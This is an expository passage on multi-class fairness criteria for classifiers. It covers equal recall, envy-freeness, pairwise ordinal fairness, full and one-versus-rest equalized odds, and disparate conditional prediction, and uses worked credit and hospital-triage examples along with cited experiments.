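Group envy-freeness requires that the members of each group, on average, value their own outcomes at least as highly as the outcomes of the other group:

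average of u(x, outcome of x) over group a ≥ average of u(x, outcome of y) over all pairs of x in a and y in b.

In the credit example, members of group b get 4.8 points on average but would get 5.5 if they received group a's outcomes, so the classifier is neither equitable nor envy-free.

When people want different things, an outcome can be envy-free without being equitable. Hossain and colleagues imagine one person who values only outcome A and another who values only outcome B. If both receive B, neither would gain by swapping, so there is no envy, but the first person has a benefit of 0 and the second a benefit of 1. This could easily happen with honours places and scholarships. In their experiments with targeted advertising, group envy-freeness was much less restrictive than group equitability, and they suggest that it may suit practical applications better.

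Both ideas include the original criterion as a special case. Hossain and colleagues prove this by considering only people truly in class 1 and setting the benefit to 1 for a favourable prediction and 0 for the other, which makes average benefit equal to recall. The restriction to one true class matters because comparing average benefit over whole groups is closer to demographic parity, and even a perfect classifier can fail that test. For example, if the true shares of prime, subprime and reject are 50%, 30% and 20% in group a and 20%, 30% and 50% in group b, perfect predictions give average benefits of 6.8 and 3.8.

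### Classes with an order

Credit tiers, urgency levels and risk bands are ordered, but the per-class criterion ignores that order. *Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression* (Kleindessner, Samadi and colleagues, 2021) considers a hiring model that rates applicants as bad, okay, good or excellent. It notes that an applicant who should be "okay" would feel unfairly treated if rated "bad", but probably not if rated "good". The paper argues that standard equal opportunity does not suit such scales because it requires a single preferred outcome and treats all others as equal.

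Their alternative compares pairs. Draw one person at random from each group, and require

P(a's member rated higher | a's member truly higher) = P(b's member rated higher | b's member truly higher).

In the credit example, an applicant from group a who truly belongs in a higher tier than an applicant from group b gets the higher tier 81% of the time. When the applicant from group b is the one who belongs in the higher tier, this happens 68% of the time. The pairwise criterion detects this difference of about 13 percentage points even though all the recalls are equal, and it does so without assigning values to the tiers. It also gives the same result if the order is reversed, so an auditor can apply it before deciding which end of the scale is good.

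Such gaps can be large in real data. Kleindessner and colleagues found a 23-point gap between women and men when a standard model for ordered classes predicted how recently people had used cannabis, and a 58-point gap between predominantly white and other communities when it predicted levels of crime. Their training method made the gaps much smaller with a similar average error.

The pairwise criterion suits competitions best. One example is a marketplace that rates cars from one to ten, where vendors care mainly about not losing comparisons they should win. The criterion suits a court less well, because a defendant has little interest in outranking another defendant. A classifier that gives everyone the same label satisfies both the pairwise and the per-class criteria. With more than two classes, a classifier with identical confusion matrices in both groups can fail the pairwise criterion,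 because the mix of pairs depends on each group's base rates.

Kleindessner and colleagues also sketch, but do not test, two criteria that count only downgrades as harm. The first requires the average cost of downgrades to be the same in every group, counting zero for people who are not downgraded. If each tier lost has a cost of 1, the average is 0.12 in group a and 0.20 in group b. The second averages only over the people whom the model downgrades, so a classifier could satisfy it while downgrading one group ten times as often as another, provided that the average cost among those downgraded was the same.

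### The objection that utilities are contested

Supporters of the per-class criterion can reply that nobody agrees on what a subprime loan or an honours place is worth, whereas recall requires only groups, true classes and predictions. Hossain and colleagues explain that research on fair division usually avoids averaging utilities across people for a related reason, which is that one person's scale may differ from another's. They consider this less of a problem in machine learning, where utility can often represent the chance of a preferred outcome or a financial effect. But they also cite work showing that the financial effect of the same mistake may depend on a person's wealth. Whoever writes the table of values can also abuse it. In the example, a lender could erase the gap in benefit among true prime applicants by valuing subprime loans at 0.

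However, Hossain and colleagues prove that a classifier built without knowledge of utilities can guarantee group equitability only by assigning everyone to a class uniformly at random. They conclude that, without this knowledge, adjusting a finished classifier's predictions cannot produce fairness beyond the binary case. Putzel and Lee call that "not entirely correct", since their own algorithm does equalise recall across groups. The two results are compatible because Hossain and colleagues' concerns benefits that can differ from person to person, while Putzel and Lee's concerns entries of the confusion matrix.

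Recall isn't neutral either when an auditor uses it to measure opportunity, because this assumes that a correct prediction is worth 1 to the applicant and every mistake 0. An applicant who belongs in the reject tier would then be better off refused than given a loan. Few applicants would agree. Grazioso and colleagues add that choosing the outcome categories is itself a normative decision, which an organisation has to justify before anyone computes a metric.

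People who agree only on the order of the outcomes can sometimes still agree on which group is favoured. In each row of the credit example, group a gets prime loans at least as often as group b, and gets loans of any kind at least as often. Any table that ranks prime above subprime and subprime above rejection therefore favours group a, and the exact values affect only the size of the gap. If group b had received more prime loans but also more rejections, the favoured group would depend on the values, and an auditor would need to report the result under several tables.

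## Differences in mistakes that equal recall does not detect

Per-class equal opportunity makes the share of mistakes in each true class equal across groups, because that share is 1 minus recall. It does not restrict which wrong class people are assigned to. In the credit example, a model with equal recalls therefore rejected more true subprime applicants in one group than in the other, and the same can happen wherever some mistakes are worse than others.

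In each row of a conditional confusion matrix, the K − 1 mistake rates must add up to 1 − recall, so K − 2 of them can still vary. Across all K rows, equal recall between two groups therefore leaves K(K − 2) equalized-odds equations unenforced. With 28 occupations, for example, a classifier could recognise equal shares of female and male surgeons but mislabel the women it misses as nurses and the men it misses as physicians.

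The higher the recall, the less the groups' mistakes can differ. If the classifier finds 95% of a class in both groups, the groups can differ only in which wrong classes it assigns to the other 5%. If it finds 70%, they can differ in how it misclassifies the remaining 30%.

### Missed emergencies in two groups

Suppose a hospital's model sorts patients into emergency, urgent and routine, and each group has 1,000 patients. The counts are invented.

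| True class | Group a: placed in emergency / urgent / routine | Group b: placed in emergency / urgent / routine | Recall in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 70 / 30 / 0 | 70 / 0 / 30 | 70% |
| Urgent | 30 / 240 / 30 | 30 / 240 / 30 | 80% |
| Routine | 0 / 60 / 540 | 0 / 60 / 540 | 90% |

Each class has the same recall in both groups, so per-class equal opportunity holds. But the model sends the emergencies it misses to the urgent queue in group a and to the routine queue in group b. If the hospital sees emergency patients at once, urgent patients after one hour and routine patients after four, true emergencies wait 18 minutes on average in group a and 72 minutes in group b. Comparing the groups' false positive rates for each class, with all other classes merged as the negative class, would reveal this difference, but mistakes on patients from other true classes can hide a similar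 one.

Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2025) give a similar medical example in *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers*. A patient whose heart attack the classifier labels as an anxiety attack may get no care, while one whose heart attack it labels as a stroke may only get care later. If one group gets a certain kind of misdiagnosis more often, this could indicate bias and also lead to worse treatment.

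### Comparing the whole matrix

Full equalized odds addresses this by comparing every entry of the confusion matrix between groups. The triage model fails this test because it places 30% of true emergencies in the urgent queue and none in the routine queue for group a, and the reverse for group b.

Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, defend this definition against two weaker ones that also reduce to equalized odds with two classes. One of these picks a single predicted class and compares how often members of each true class are assigned to it, so it compares only one column of the matrix. They object that this gives one class a special status. Equal opportunity assumes a preferred outcome, but equalized odds does not, and in the binary case it makes no difference which of the two predictions the formula mentions.

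With three classes, the result of an audit can depend on which column the auditor checks. In the triage example, the model labels 70% of true emergencies, 10% of true urgent cases and no routine cases as emergencies in both groups. An auditor who checked only the emergency column would therefore miss the difference of 30 percentage points in the routine column.

The other weaker definition compares only the diagonal, so it is equivalent to per-class equal opportunity. Sabato and colleagues reject it because it implies that all wrong predictions affect people the same way. A misdiagnosed patient may care a great deal about which wrong diagnosis they received.

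This argument shows that equal recall needs an extra assumption about mistakes. It is about what equalized odds should mean, so it does not show that equal recall is useless as a criterion of its own. Sabato and colleagues describe their own definition as the "strongest possible notion of group fairness" that depends only on the confusion matrices. That restriction matters because demographic parity and the pairwise criterion for ordered classes can both fail even when the matrices are identical.

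Another reason to prefer full equalized odds is that it is exactly the condition that guarantees equal average benefit within every true class, whatever value each outcome has. If two groups have the same row for a true class, their members in that class have the same average benefit under any set of values. If the rows differ in even one entry, giving that outcome a value of 1 and all the others 0 produces a gap. People who disagree about how much a routine or urgent label harms an emergency patient can therefore still accept the criterion as sufficient. The guarantee assumes that an outcome's value depends only on the true and predicted classes, so it fails if the same mistake harms one group more than the other.

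### Nearly equal mistakes

Off-diagonal Equality requires each type of mistake to be equally common in every group. Because each row of the matrix sums to 1, this also implies equal recall, but only if the mistake rates match exactly. Grazioso and colleagues measure each criterion by the largest difference between groups in any entry it covers, and note that practitioners usually accept a classifier if this difference is below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 percentage points and a true class has two mistake rates of 10% each in one group and 14% each in the other. Both differences are 4 points, so the classifier passes, but recall is 80% in the first group and 72% in the second. With K classes, differences of up to ε in each mistake rate allow a recall gap of up to (K − 1)ε. For 28 classes, differences of just under 1 point allow a gap of almost 27 points. An auditor who allows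 a tolerance should therefore check recall separately.

### Distance from a common baseline

The largest difference between two entries does not show how many people it affects. Comparing groups in pairs also becomes unwieldy when there are many groups. The 50 American states, for example, make 1,225 pairs. Sabato and colleagues instead measure the share of the population that the classifier treats differently from a common baseline. They first called this measure "unfairness" and later "disparate conditional prediction".

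The baseline is an imaginary confusion matrix C that is the same for every group. The measure treats each row of a group's real matrix M as a mixture of the baseline row and a pattern N that is specific to the group:

M_g(j, k) = (1 − η_g(j)) × C(j, k) + η_g(j) × N_g(j, k).

Here η_g(j) is the share of people in group g with true class j whose predictions follow the group's own pattern instead of the baseline. The total share of people whom the classifier treats differently is the sum of the η_g(j), each weighted by the share of the whole population that is in group g and has true class j. Nobody can observe the baseline, so the measure uses the one that minimizes this total.

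For a given baseline, η is easy to find. No part of the mixture can be negative, so (1 − η_g(j)) × C(j, k) can never exceed M_g(j, k). The smallest possible η is therefore 1 minus the smallest ratio of M_g(j, k) to C(j, k), taken over the classes that the baseline uses. For true emergencies in the triage example, four possible baselines give these results:

| Baseline: emergency / urgent / routine | η in group a | η in group b | Average |
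|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% / 0% (same as group a) | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 70% / 0% / 30% (same as group b) | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 70% / 15% / 15% (average of the groups) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% / 0% / 0% (perfect recognition) | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The last baseline is the best possible. If a baseline sends any emergencies to the urgent queue, group b has nothing to match them, so η is 100% there. Likewise, if it sends any to the routine queue, group a has nothing to match them. The classifier therefore treats 30% of emergency patients differently from the closest baseline. Since emergencies are 10% of all patients and the other rows are identical, this is 3% of patients overall.

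Sabato and colleagues argue that a share of the population is easier to interpret than a sum of differences or ratios. It always lies between 0 and 1, and an auditor can compare it directly with the error rate. They also claim that a large disparity in diagnosing a rare disease would produce a high value, but under the formula, a true class that contains 1% of the population can add at most 1 percentage point to the total, however badly the classifier treats one group. In their own experiments on cancer, they divide the results by how common each cancer is. An auditor concerned about a rare class should likewise report the share within that class.

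The measure cannot exceed the classifier's error rate. With perfect recognition as the baseline, η is 1 minus recall in every row, and these shares add up to the error rate. A very accurate classifier therefore scores well even if most of its mistakes fall on one group.

### Treating some mistakes as equivalent

Full equalized odds distinguishes between all types of mistakes, which is often too strict. Sabato and colleagues let an auditor relax it by merging, for each true class, the predicted labels that the auditor considers interchangeable. The measure is then calculated from the merged table. In their example, a model predicts how people will vote, and it may not matter which of two similar parties it wrongly predicts.

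If the mapping merges nothing, the measure is zero only under full equalized odds. If it merges all the mistakes in each row, the measure is zero exactly when per-class equal opportunity holds. Other mappings that keep correct predictions separate from mistakes give criteria between these two. A mapping can also fall outside this range by merging a mistake with the correct answer, for instance if a hospital decides that calling a routine patient urgent does that patient no harm.

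Merging labels cannot increase the measure, because any mixture that fits the full table also fits the merged one. In the triage example, merging all the wrong labels into one makes the emergency row 70% correct and 30% wrong in both groups, so the measure falls from 30% of emergencies to zero.

With two groups, an auditor who sorts the mistakes in each row into m kinds needs m constraints per row. For 28 occupations and three kinds of mistake per row, that makes 84 constraints, compared with 28 for equal recall and 756 for full equalized odds. The auditor has to justify the sorting, but this takes less agreement than a full table of values, since people only need to decide which mistakes are equally bad.

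### Results for birth and census records

With two classes, a short calculation gives the exact value of the measure. With more than two, Sabato and colleagues know of no efficient way to find the best baseline, so they calculate lower and upper bounds on the value. For the lower bound, they find the best baseline for each predicted class separately. For the upper bound, they build a baseline one class at a time and then improve it in small steps.

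They tested the method on records of about 3.8 million American births in 2017. Using only information available before labour, they trained a decision tree to predict which of five types of labour, such as spontaneous or Caesarean, each mother would have. The tree was wrong 30.8% of the time. They then measured how far the tree was from satisfying full equalized odds for four ways of dividing the births into groups.

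| Births grouped by | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Type of attendant, such as midwife or doctor | 1.91% | 2.08% |
| Who paid, such as Medicare or private insurance | 1.74% | 1.89% |
| Father's race | 0.92% | 1.28% |
| Mother's race | 0.65% | 1.12% |

For the type of attendant, the classifier treated about one birth in 50 differently from the common baseline. All four figures are far below the error rate, so the classifier made many mistakes but mostly similar ones in each group. This is less reassuring for small groups, because if a racial group made up 0.5% of mothers, the classifier could treat all of them differently and add only half a percentage point to the total. The figures also combine differences in recall with differences in mistakes, so they do not measure how much comparing recall alone would have missed.

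The bounds are not always this close. Sabato and colleagues also trained classifiers on the 1990 American census, grouping people by the state where they worked. For one decision tree with three classes, both bounds were 1.85%, which gives the exact value. For another with eight classes, they were 8.29% and 23.61%. That tree's error rate of 22.61% is also an upper bound, so the search for a good baseline had stopped at one worse than perfect recognition. Even using 22.61% as the upper bound, the classifier could treat anywhere from one person in 12 to more than one in five differently.

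### Checking a classifier from published totals

Outside auditors often have no confusion matrices, but may know how many people in each group belong to each class and how many the classifier places there. Sabato and colleagues show with a yes-or-no example that these totals can be informative. Two regions have equal populations. In one, 30% of people are truly positive and the classifier labels 50% positive. In the other, both figures are 70%. Without further information, the error rate could be as low as 10%. But if the classifier satisfies equalized odds, recall r and false positive rate f must be the same in both regions:

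0.3r + 0.7f = 0.5 and 0.7r + 0.3f = 0.7.

The only solution is a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 35%, which gives an error rate of 25%. A company that claimed both equalized odds and an error rate of 10% would be wrong about at least one.

With more classes, more sets of confusion matrices can match the same totals. For births grouped by attendant, Sabato and colleagues found a set that matched the decision tree's totals with only 0.75% of births treated differently, although the real figure was at least 1.91%. One therefore could not prove a value above 0.75% from the totals alone. To calculate a lower bound on this percentage, they consider only the recalls and ignore the types of mistake. This calculation uses per-class equal opportunity as a simpler substitute for the full criterion.

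### Choosing between the two criteria

The reasons for requiring only equal recall are mostly practical. Recall is calculated from every member of a class in a group, whereas the mistakes may be divided among many wrong classes. Suppose a test set contains 100 female surgeons and the classifier recognises 55 of them. The other 45 are spread over 27 wrong occupations, fewer than two in each on average, and the auditor would have to compare each of these small counts with the one for men. Even if a classifier satisfied every equation exactly in the population, testing each one at the 5% level would produce about 38 false alarms for full equalized odds, compared with one or two for equal recall. Full equalized odds can also reduce accuracy more, since it rules out some classifiers that equal recall allows.

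These drawbacks may not be justified when the mistakes have similar consequences. A recruiter will probably reject a surgeon's profile whether the job is in accounting or architecture. Full equalized odds would still count it as a violation if surgeons in one group were more often misclassified as accountants and those in another as architects.

In triage, the consequences of different mistakes are too unequal for equal recall to be enough. Even a model that recognises 99% of emergencies in each group can send the remaining 1% to the routine queue in only one group. The full criterion does not guarantee good treatment either, because the hospital could satisfy it by moving group a's 30 missed emergencies to the routine queue as well, which would help nobody.

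Grazioso and colleagues treat the choice between equal recall alone and full equalized odds as a choice between conceptions of equality, and recommend that developers document it. Often the best choice is a requirement between the two. For the triage model, an auditor could require equal recall in all three classes and also require that the same share of each group's emergencies be sent to the routine queue. This takes four constraints instead of the six in full equalized odds, and it detects the difference that equal recall misses. The model could still make different mistakes about each group's urgent and routine patients, so the hospital would need to explain why those differences matter less.

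## Merging all other classes into "the rest"

The one-versus-rest table for a class gives the false positive rate as well as recall. Per-class equal opportunity uses only recall. An auditor who also wants to know about mistakes can compare both rates, and this gives a stricter criterion called one-versus-rest equalized odds. Besides equal recall, it requires for every class k and every pair of groups a and b that

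P(predicted k | not truly k, group a) = P(predicted k | not truly k, group b).

Putzel and Lee call this "classwise" equality of odds and present it as a middle way between per-class equal opportunity and full equalized odds. The formula in their main text mistakenly conditions on the prediction being wrong, but their appendix uses the ordinary false positive rate.

In *FairMT*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) build the same two rates into a method for training one model on several tasks at once. They write that multi-class fairness "is evaluated in a one-vs-rest manner". Zhang and colleagues instead define equalized odds separately for every pair of true and predicted classes, without merging any, as does *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026).

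Merging has the advantage of leaving fewer rates to compare. With two groups and 28 occupations, the one-versus-rest version has 56 equations, two per class, while full equalized odds has 756. With only two classes, "the rest" is a single class, so the two criteria are identical. With three classes, both criteria have six equations, but neither implies the other.

### The false positive rate as a weighted average

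Suppose group g has N people, and p_g(j) is the base rate of class j in that group. As before, M_g(j, k) is the share of the group's members truly in class j whom the classifier places in class k. Then N × p_g(j) people truly belong to class j, and N × p_g(j) × M_g(j, k) of them end up in class k. Adding these numbers over every class except k gives the false positives for class k. The group has N × (1 − p_g(k)) people outside class k, so after dividing, N cancels:

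false positive rate for k in group g = sum over all j other than k of w_g(j) × M_g(j, k),

where w_g(j) = p_g(j) / (1 − p_g(k)).

Because the weights add up to 1, the false positive rate is an average of the mistakes in column k of the matrix, weighted by how common each of the other classes is in that group. Putzel and Lee derive an equivalent formula in their appendix to show that their algorithm can enforce the criterion. Recall is a single entry in the matrix, so it doesn't involve these weights.

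Averaging makes differences look smaller, especially when they affect a rare class. In the earlier triage example, the model sends none of group a's true emergencies to the routine queue but 30% of group b's. Emergencies are only a quarter of the patients who are not truly routine, so the false positive rate for routine is 7.5% in group a and 15% in group b, and the difference shrinks from 30 percentage points to 7.5. In the urgent column, the same 30-point difference shrinks to 4.3 points, which would pass an audit with a tolerance of 5 points.

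With many classes, the effect is much stronger. Rappers make up about 0.35% of the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Suppose they were equally rare among women and men, and a classifier labelled half of the female rappers, but none of the male rappers, as comedians. These errors would make the false positive rate for comedians differ between women and men by less than 0.2 percentage points.

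### Identical matrices with unequal rates

Because the weights come from each group's own base rates, the false positive rates can differ even when the classifier treats both groups the same way. Suppose a credit model places 30% of true prime applicants and 5% of true reject applicants in the subprime tier, regardless of group. Each group has 100 applicants who are not truly subprime, but the mix of prime and reject applicants differs between the groups.

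| True tier | Chance of a subprime label | Group a: applicants / labelled subprime | Group b: applicants / labelled subprime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | 30% | 80 / 24 | 20 / 6 |
| Reject | 5% | 20 / 1 | 80 / 4 |
| Total | | 100 / 25 | 100 / 10 |

If an auditor merges prime and reject, the false positive rate for subprime is 25% in group a and 10% in group b, a gap of 15 points. Full equalized odds still holds exactly if the rest of the two matrices is also identical.

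Trying to close this gap can create a new disparity. Hu and colleagues use the group with the lowest false positive rate as the standard and penalise the others for exceeding it, so here the penalty would push group a's rate down towards 10%. If the model reached 10% by changing only its treatment of true prime applicants, it would wrongly downgrade 9 of the 80 in group a, or about 11%, but still 30% of those in group b.

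An auditor can avoid such false alarms by applying the same weights to both groups. With equal weights for prime and reject, the rate is 17.5% in each group. The auditor can also look at the individual mistake rates in the column. The false positive rate always lies between the smallest and largest of these, so the mix of classes matters little if they are close together. Here they are 5% and 30%, so a difference in the mix alone could produce a gap of up to 25 points.

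### Equal rates with different mistakes

Differences can still cancel out when the groups have common weights. Suppose that, in each group, half of the patients who are not truly urgent are emergencies and half are routine. The model labels 30% of emergencies and 10% of routine patients as urgent in group a, and the reverse in group b. The false positive rate for urgent is 20% in both groups, although emergencies in group a are three times as likely to be labeled urgent as those in group b. Putzel and Lee acknowledge that their criterion lets a classifier "trade" one kind of mistake against another within a group.

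The problem may show up in the tables for the other classes. If recall for emergencies is the same in both groups, more of group b's missed emergencies must be going to the routine queue, which tends to raise group b's false positive rate for the routine class. But mistakes on truly urgent patients can offset this too, so that all the tables match across the two groups. In the following invented example, each group has 100 patients in each class.

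| True class | Group a: placed in emergency / urgent / routine | Group b: placed in emergency / urgent / routine |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 70 / 30 / 0 | 70 / 0 / 30 |
| Urgent | 0 / 70 / 30 | 30 / 70 / 0 |
| Routine | 30 / 0 / 70 | 0 / 30 / 70 |

For every class in both groups, the classifier finds 70 of the 100 members and wrongly adds 30 of the 200 other patients. Recall is 70% and the false positive rate is 15%, so one-versus-rest equalized odds holds exactly. The merged tables contain the same four counts, so every statistic calculated from them also matches, including precision and the share of patients placed in each class. But all six mistake rates differ by 30 percentage points between the groups. Group a's missed emergencies go to the urgent queue, while group b's go to the routine queue, where they wait three hours longer.

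With three classes and equal base rates across groups, this circular pattern is the only kind of difference that can exist without appearing in any of the tables. With more classes, there are many others. For 28 occupations, equal recall leaves 728 of the equations in full equalized odds unenforced, and also requiring equal false positive rates reduces that number only to 701. The 28 false positive rates add only 27 independent equations because everyone receives exactly one prediction, so the last rate follows from the others. Comparing false positive rates as well as recall is therefore useful with three classes but adds very little with dozens.

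### An extra condition when base rates differ

If base rates are the same in every group, full equalized odds implies the one-versus-rest version, because the weights are also the same. If base rates differ, the one-versus-rest version also restricts how well the classifier can recognise one class compared with another.

The restriction follows from the identity used for the lender's approval rates, which gives the share of a group placed in a class from the recall, false positive rate and base rate for that class. These shares must add up to 100% over all the classes. If two groups have the same recalls and false positive rates, subtracting one total from the other leaves

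sum over all k of (recall for k − false positive rate for k) × (difference in base rates for k) = 0.

The equation always holds with two classes, but it may not with three or more. Suppose that 40% of group a are truly prime, 40% subprime and 20% reject, while the shares in group b are 20%, 60% and 20%. The equation then holds only if recall minus the false positive rate is the same for prime as for subprime. If recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 10% for prime, the difference is 70 points. If the figures for subprime are 70% and 20%, the difference is 50 points, so no model can have these rates in both groups. To satisfy the criterion, a developer might have to make the model worse at recognising prime applicants.

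Full equalized odds never requires this, because two groups with different base rates can share any conditional confusion matrix. Putzel and Lee's results are consistent with this difference. When they adjusted classifiers on four real datasets, exact one-versus-rest equalized odds increased prediction error more than their other three criteria did, including full equalized odds. They did not test whether unequal base rates were the cause, but the result suggests that the one-versus-rest version is not simply a weaker requirement.

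### Experiments with merged classes

Grazioso and colleagues tested how much merging classes changes the results of a fairness audit. They used two datasets with three classes each. One was Adult, which covers 48,842 people from the American census and usually has two classes, income above $50,000 a year and income at or below it. They split the lower-income class in two by education and removed all education data from the classifier's inputs. After they dropped incomplete records, 39% of people had a low income and less education, 36% had a low income and more education, and 25% had a high income.

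The other dataset records whether students dropped out (32%), graduated (50%) or were still enrolled (18%). Grazioso and colleagues compared groups by sex and race in Adult, by gender and international status in the student data, and by both attributes combined in each dataset.

They trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and split each dataset into ten parts, or folds, so that each fold served once as the test data. They measured the differences between groups in three ways:

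- **Merged before training:** they turned the labels into one class against the rest and trained a new yes-or-no forest.
- **Merged afterwards:** they trained a forest on all three classes and merged its predictions only for the audit.
- **Native:** they audited the three-class forest without merging and reported the largest difference between any two groups for any class. For equalized odds, this means the largest difference in any entry of the matrix.

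They then averaged each measure over the ten folds. The table shows some of their results, in percentage points, with the three methods in the order above. For equalized odds, each merged figure is the larger of the gap in recall and the gap in the false positive rate.

| Dataset, groups and class | Demographic parity gap: before / afterwards / native | Equalized odds gap: before / afterwards / native |
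|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex: low income, less education | 2.4 / 4.9 / 32.3 | 7.0 / 9.1 / 33.4 |
| Adult, by sex: low income, more education | 34.5 / 32.3 / 32.3 | 33.6 / 33.4 / 33.4 |
| Adult, by sex: high income | 26.1 / 27.4 / 32.3 | 15.6 / 17.8 / 33.4 |
| Students, by gender and international status: dropout | 32.1 / 39.2 / 48.4 | 32.6 / 43.1 / 61.4 |
| Students, by gender and international status: enrolled | 23.8 / 26.6 / 48.4 | 55.7 / 44.6 / 61.4 |
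| Students, by gender and international status: graduate | 45.4 / 41.4 / 48.4 | 47.9 / 39.8 / 61.4 |

Most of the merged figures are lower than the native ones. Grazioso and colleagues conclude that merging usually hides disparities, by up to about 40 points. The largest difference they cite is in precision for dropouts in the student data, where the gap was 23.5 points for the yes-or-no forest and 63.3 for the native measure. In an appendix experiment that added synthetic examples to the student training data, the shortfall reached 44 points on a version of demographic parity that makes separate comparisons for students who had moved away to study and those who had not.

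Merging can also exaggerate a disparity. The largest exaggeration in their main results was in the accuracy gap for enrolled students, which was 40.4 points when they merged the other classes before training and 24.3 points in the native audit. They attribute this to the rarity of the class. The yes-or-no forest correctly rejected 92% of students who were not enrolled but found only 42% of those who were, so differences in the groups' mix of classes inflated the gap.

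Grazioso and colleagues call merging classes an unreliable basis for audits because nobody knows in advance which class has the largest disparity. They recommend native multi-class measures instead.

### Comparing one class with the largest of three

Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Each merged figure describes one class, while the native figure is the largest over all three, so the merged figure for a class with a small disparity will look like an underestimate even if it is exact. Using one-versus-rest properly means checking every class, so the fair comparison is between the native figure and the largest of the three merged ones.

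For demographic parity, the largest gap for any single class equals the native three-class gap by definition within each fold, because the share of a group that the three-class forest places in a class doesn't depend on whether the auditor merges the others. In the Adult dataset, the gaps between the sexes for the three classes are 4.9, 32.3 and 27.4 points, and the native gap is also 32.3. Grazioso and colleagues report an underestimate of 27.4 points for people with a low income and less education, but this is just the difference between the smallest gap and the largest.

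The table below makes this comparison for the three-class forests in all six main experiments, again in percentage points.

| Dataset and groups | Demographic parity: largest merged gap / native | Equalized odds: largest merged gap / native |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 32.3 / 32.3 | 33.4 / 33.4 |
| Adult, by race | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.2 / 11.9 |
| Adult, by sex and race | 33.9 / 34.6 | 35.8 / 36.1 |
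| Students, by gender | 23.5 / 23.5 | 11.7 / 14.9 |
| Students, by international status | 13.7 / 17.2 | 26.3 / 41.6 |
| Students, by gender and international status | 41.4 / 48.4 | 44.6 / 61.4 |

The differences that remain for demographic parity come from averaging over folds. Suppose one class has gaps of 50 and 30 points in two successive folds, and another has gaps of 30 and 50. Each class averages 40 points, but the largest gap in each fold is 50, so the native average is 50. An auditor who took the largest merged gap in each fold before averaging would also get 50.

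This effect is strongest when the groups are small and the class with the largest gap changes from fold to fold. International men are only 0.68% of the students, so each test fold contains very few of them. In that experiment, the averaged figures differ by 7 points even though merging loses no information about demographic parity.

Precision for a class also stays the same when an auditor merges the other classes after training, so the same reasoning applies. Accuracy can change, because merging changes which predictions count as correct. If the auditor checks high income against the rest, the forest's prediction counts as correct even when it places someone with less education in the class with more education. The merged and native accuracy gaps therefore measure different things, and either can be larger.

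The figures for merging before training are harder to interpret because they come from different classifiers. They may accurately measure the yes-or-no forests even when they differ from the three-class forest's figures. The change of classifier accounts for most of the exaggeration in the accuracy gap among enrolled students. When Grazioso and colleagues merged the three-class forest's predictions instead, the gap was 28.1 points, only 3.8 above the native figure.

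### Where merging does lose information

For equalized odds, merging can lose information because it averages mistakes from different true classes. Among the students, the largest merged gap by international status was 26.3 points, compared with 41.6 for the native measure. Some of this difference again comes from averaging over folds, and the published averages are not enough to separate the two causes. But the circular triage example shows that merging can completely hide a 30-point gap, even in a single test set with no sampling error.

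The loss does not always occur. In the Adult dataset, with groups defined by sex, the merged and native figures for equalized odds agree to four decimal places. This is probably because the largest gap in each fold was in recall for people with a low income and more education, and merging does not change recall.

Grazioso and colleagues left equal recall out of their comparison, on the grounds that the binary and multi-class criteria cover different parts of the confusion matrix. For the three-class forest, each class's recall would have been identical in the merged and native tables. Their experiments are therefore no reason to distrust one-versus-rest tables for measuring recall gaps, as long as the auditor checks every class and merges only the predictions of the classifier in use. To compare mistakes, the auditor needs the full confusion matrix.

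Grazioso and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases but does not specify which set of labels to use, so a provider might formally comply by checking only a merged, yes-or-no version of the decision. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I.

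## Fair yes-or-no classifiers that combine into an unfair one

One-versus-rest is also a way to build a classifier. Engineers have many tools for making yes-or-no classifiers fair and far fewer for K classes, so it is tempting to work on one class at a time:

1. For each class k, train a yes-or-no classifier that scores every person for k and accepts those who score above a cut-off.
2. Make each classifier satisfy equal opportunity, for example by giving each group its own cut-off, as the lender did with 620 and 580.
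3. Place each person in the class with the highest score.

After step 2, classifier k accepts the same share of the true members of class k in every group. But step 3 places people in class k only if their score for k is higher than their scores for all the other classes. Equal opportunity does not restrict false positives, so the other classifiers can score true members of class k higher in one group than in another.

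### Losing members to a rival class

Suppose each group has 100 true members of class 1, and the class-1 classifier accepts 80 of them in each group. In group b, a quarter of those 80 score higher for class 2 than for class 1. In both groups, the 20 rejected members score higher for some other class.

| True members of class 1 | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the class-1 classifier | 80 | 80 |
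| Accepted, but with a higher score for class 2 | 0 | 20 |
| Finally placed in class 1 | 80 | 60 |

Final recall for class 1 is 80% in group a and 60% in group b, even though every yes-or-no classifier may satisfy equal opportunity exactly. In general, let r be the recall of the yes-or-no classifier, q the share of accepted members whom a rival class outscores, and s the share of rejected members whose score for the class is still their highest. Then

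final recall = r(1 − q) + (1 − r)s.

Step 2 equalises r across the groups but does not ensure that q or s is equal. Here s is 0 in both groups, but q is 0 in group a and 0.25 in group b.

Equalising false positive rates as well would not solve the problem. Suppose the class-2 classifier accepts 20 true members of class 1 in both groups. In group a, they are the 20 whom the class-1 classifier rejects, while in group b they are among the 80 it accepts. Each classifier then has the same rates in both groups, but final recall can still be 80% and 60%. The groups differ in how the classifiers' decisions overlap, which an auditor cannot see by checking each classifier separately, but a one-versus-rest table of the final predictions would show the gap in recall.

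Step 3 can also undo the correction directly. Suppose every cut-off is 0.5, except that the engineer lowers the class-1 cut-off for group b to 0.4. A member of group b scores 0.45 for class 1 and 0.48 for class 2. Only the class-1 classifier accepts this person, but step 3 assigns them to class 2 because that score is higher. The engineer can prevent this by subtracting each cut-off from its score before comparing them. Anyone whom exactly one classifier accepts then goes to that class, and recall can differ between groups only because of people accepted by several classifiers or by none.

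### The same problem with demographic parity

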